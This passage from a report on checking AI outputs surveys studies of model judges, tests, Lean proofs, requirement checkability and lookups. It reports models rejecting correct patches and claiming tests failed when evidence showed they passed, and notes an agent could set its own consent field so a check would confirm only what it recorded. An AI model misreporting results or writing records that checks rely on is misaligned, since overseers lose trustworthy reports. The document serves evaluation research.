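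Models that review hardware designs show a similar imbalance. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of circuit descriptions, one correct and one buggy in each pair, and used simulation to establish which was which. Eleven models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but across all 12, the models rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best, with 3.5% false positives and 1.8% false negatives.

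The simulator also wrongly failed six designs that were functionally equivalent to the correct ones, because of quirks in how it handled timing and starting values. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers apparently missed. Mahmud also compared natural and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, which supports the concern that planted errors make judges look better than they are.

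A correct rejection can also come with a false reason. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but identified the real defect in only 41%. A developer who followed its explanations for the other rejections would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

Other comparisons suggest that the strength of the judge matters a lot. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges with Vouch, a system that runs checks on model-written simulation programs. When both accepted the same number of answers, a judge based on Claude Haiku accepted more wrong ones than Vouch (1.1% against 0.2%). A judge based on Claude Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, and it accepted 94.1% of answers overall, compared with Vouch's 84.2%. However, its lead in the number of correct answers accepted did not hold up when the researchers resampled whole runs.

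*LMR-BENCH* (2025) tested agents on reproducing code from language-model research. The judge did worse than unit tests, which run small parts of a program. It tended to reject correct code that differed from the reference. In nearly all of its disagreements with human annotators, it rejected code that they accepted.

Changes to large software projects are harder to review than short functions, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied patches that coding agents wrote for real projects. One patch was supposed to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject a setting unless it was true or false. The patch checked whether the value was in (True, False), but in Python 1 equals True, so it still accepted 1. The patch looked sensible and came with its own test, but it failed the project's official test.

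Guo and colleagues gave six reviewing models an organised but unchecked account of 122 patches. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective patches and rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. With the official test results, it classified all 122 correctly. This was easy because the same tests supplied the labels, so the model only had to read the result. But Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches even with the test results. In a related experiment, models that rejected good patches said the tests had failed, although the evidence showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that a program act directly on a clear result, so that a small model cannot misread it.

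Running code helps a reviewer find faults in a program only if the reviewer runs that program. Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it ran only its own corrected version. Those runs could show whether the correction worked, but not whether the original was faulty. The agent accepted no buggy programs and rejected 18% of the correct ones.

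### What a passing test leaves open

A test can encode the wrong answer. One problem in Farrag's study is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A program labelled as correct made the same kind of mistake, returning 6 for an input of 7, and passed its tests.

Such problems are common even in widely used test sets. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems for testing coding agents, are broken. Some tests check for details missing from the task description, so they reject correct programs. Others cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass. Human reviewers chose weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision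 did so in 4.1%.

Code can also pass good tests and still be unsuitable. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

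Some of these rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half behaved wrongly. In other cases, the maintainers found that a patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt without feedback.

#### Tests that repeat the error

Developers often ask a model to write the tests as well, which can defeat the second step of an external demand. If the model that wrote the sorting function derived a test from its own code, it might record March, February, January as the expected result, and the function would pass.

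Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They collected 318 Java methods with real bugs, along with the fixed versions, and had 11 models write tests from one version or the other. One method should return true when two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if they are stored in different formats. The buggy version returns false when the formats differ, and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring false.

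When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests passed on that code and failed on the fixed version, compared with 0.46% when they were given the fixed code. The share of tests that exposed the bug changed by more percentage points, falling from 8.51% with the fixed code to 2.98% with the buggy code. Most tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed version, so they did not distinguish between the two.

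Hiding the code helped. The table shows the average number of methods, out of 318, for which a model wrote at least one test of each kind.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a test that exposed the bug | Methods with a test that endorsed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 45 | 62 |
| Buggy code and a description | 52 | 61 |
| Description only | 73 | 48 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |

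A model wrote each description from the buggy code, with instructions to say what the method was meant to do. Some descriptions presented the bug as intended behaviour, which helps explain why tests that accept buggy behaviour remained common. A description from the person who wanted the program should be safer, but few programs have a good one.

More capable models may not avoid the problem. Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also wrote more bug-endorsing tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better may also reproduce its errors more faithfully.

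Code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it can hide this weakness. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found at least a moderate link between coverage and finding bugs when models wrote tests from correct code. Coverage of buggy code was a much poorer guide, because a test can run the faulty line and still expect the wrong result.

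One safeguard is to keep only tests that fail before a change, so that a pass afterwards shows that something has changed. Guo and colleagues did this with tests from a separate model. Of the patches that failed such a test, 82% were defective, while only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. These figures partly reflect the overall mix of patches, which was 74% defective and 26% acceptable, so a pass was hardly any evidence that a patch was right. The counts are also small, because the automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 patches.

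### Proofs and what they prove

A proof can cover every input, including ones that nobody thought to test. With a proof checker such as Lean, the producer writes a formal statement and a proof of it, and the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules, however well written it is. Lean would therefore reject attempts to prove a false statement like the one in *QEDBENCH* that GPT-5.2 Pro marked as sound, if someone had formalised the statement correctly.

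For the sorting function, the statement to prove would be that the result always contains the same patients as the input list, ordered from earliest to latest. The function that sorts the wrong way has no valid proof of this. But if the producer also writes the formal statement, it may reverse the order there as well. Lean would then accept a proof that the function puts the latest date first, which is true but not what the user wanted.

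Formal statements can also be wrong in less visible ways. If the statement omits the requirement to keep the same patients, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what it does in a textbook.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it. The certificate establishes that the steps prove the formal statement, but only someone who knows the conjecture can confirm that the statement expresses it. Checking the statement is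 usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter.

One way to check a formal statement is to try it on cases with known answers. The statement about sorting should accept January, February, March as the result for the three patients, and reject both the reverse order and an empty list. Asking a model to compare the formal statement with the original request takes less work, but the result is a judge's verdict, and the judge may misread the request in the same way the producer did.

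### Deciding what a program can check

Before any check can run, someone has to decide which requirements a program can settle. A program can check that logs were kept for 24 months by comparing dates, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. Many rules need both. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can count the days but cannot decide whether a conflict is material.

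*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which requirements a fixed procedure could check and which need judgement. Four models sorted 832 requirements. On clear cases their agreement was almost perfect, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but on 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The table shows how many requirements two of the models called checkable.

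| Model | Regulations (231 requirements) | Rules for a credit agent (73 requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 145 | 48 |

GPT-4o was the more cautious of the two on regulations but the less cautious on the agent's rules, so a developer could not just choose the more careful model. Agreement among the models was not a safe guide either. When all four called one of the agent's rules checkable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 67% for calling every rule checkable.

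More detailed instructions increased agreement on the regulations but did not make the models reliable. The models reached a new consensus on 71 requirements and were correct for 57.7% of them, whereas always answering "checkable" would have been correct for 74.6%.

A model supplied the reference labels for the regulations, so these accuracy figures are uncertain. The agent's rules also came from a single system, and the four models are old by late 2026. Rhodes repeated the test with one person's labels for 53 FINRA rules and again found low agreement, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48. On those rules, though, every model tended to err by labelling rules as needing judgement when a program would have been enough.

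#### Records that the agent writes itself

Some of the agent's rules sounded easier to check automatically than they were. One forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent writes it, so the check would confirm only what the agent recorded. To check whether the customer consented, the program needs a record the agent cannot alter, such as a signed form in another system.

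Rhodes therefore tests each proposed check before relying on it. The check must read fields that the agent cannot write, and its result must change when those fields change but not when the record is reworded. On the 73 agent rules, this procedure let through three that needed judgement, compared with seven when the only condition was agreement among all four models. It also left more work for judges, settling 27% of the rules compared with 56% for unanimous agreement.

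Even a check that meets these conditions may test only part of a rule. One of the agent's rules contained three obligations, and its check covered only one. Deciding whether a check captures the whole rule takes judgement, as does deciding whether a formal statement in Lean captures the intended claim.

### Lookups

The simplest lookup checks whether a record exists. For the relapse summary, a program could search a trial registry for the number that the producer cited. This catches invented trials with little effort, which is why Mason and Anand included citation lookups in their checking budget. The search wouldn't catch the reversal, because the trial is real.

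To catch the reversal, the program has to retrieve the result and compare it with the claim. If the registry lists relapse rates of 30% for placebo and 20% for the drug, a summary saying that the drug raised the relapse rate has the result reversed. The program can detect this only if the registry stores the rates in machine-readable form, with each rate attached to the right group. If the result appears only in a paragraph of text, a model usually has to read it and judge the claim, and the lookup just gives that model the source.

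Citations raise the same difficulty, because a lookup can confirm that a cited case exists but not that it supports the sentence. Judging support takes a reader who understands both the case and the sentence, and the models in *Is this Citation on Point?* often missed the subtler mismatches.

Rationalised outputs are even harder to check. A search for the immune cells in the relapse summary would probably find real papers about them, and a careless checker might count those papers as support. A stricter checker would look for the trial's own measurement of the cells. If the trial never measured them, the explanation is at best a guess, whatever other papers have found.

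An empty search result is weak evidence unless the record is complete. The incomplete record that misled the judges in Shah and colleagues' study would also have caused errors in a program that treated it as final.

### Users

People who need an answer can point out faults that no test or rule anticipated. A doctor who worked on the trial would see at once that the summary gets the direction wrong, and a clerk who wanted the earliest relapses first would notice the reversed list. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even a short comment like this helped models correct their answers.

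Not all users have this knowledge. Most doctors who read the summary did not work on the trial, so they have no more reason than a blind judge to doubt it. They may discover the mistake only after patients have gone without a useful drug. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an output is right, particularly when errors are fluent and users are least likely to notice them.

Users' verdicts also vary. To measure this, METR's researchers gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that their projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so they seem to have disagreed more about finishing touches than about whether the code worked. The maintainers also didn't have the automatic tests they would normally use.

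A user's objection is more useful when it leads to a lasting check. If the clerk reports that the latest relapse came first, a developer can turn the three dates into a test and run it on every later version. The test will then catch the same failure even if the next user doesn't know what the order should be.

### The checks compared

The table assumes that someone other than the producer sets up each check, except in the second row.

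| Check | Reversed errors caught | Rationalised errors caught | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Most that change behaviour on the tested inputs | Only those that lead to wrong behaviour | Low to run, moderate to write | Untested inputs and wrong expected results |
| Tests the producer wrote from its own code | Few, since the test may expect the reversed result | Few | Very low | The test can repeat the producer's error |
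| Proof checker | All that contradict the formal statement | Invalid steps in the formal proof, but not false comments around it | High to formalise, low to run | The statement may not express what the user meant |
| Lookup of a record's existence | Almost none if the record is real | Invented sources only | Very low | A real record may not support the claim |
| Lookup and comparison of a recorded value | Those that contradict the value | Those that depend on a false recorded fact | Low if the data are structured | Incomplete records, or ones the producer can write |
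| Users | Those that conflict with what a user knows or needs | Some, if the user knows the subject | Low for developers, possibly high for users | Late, uneven and inconsistent responses |
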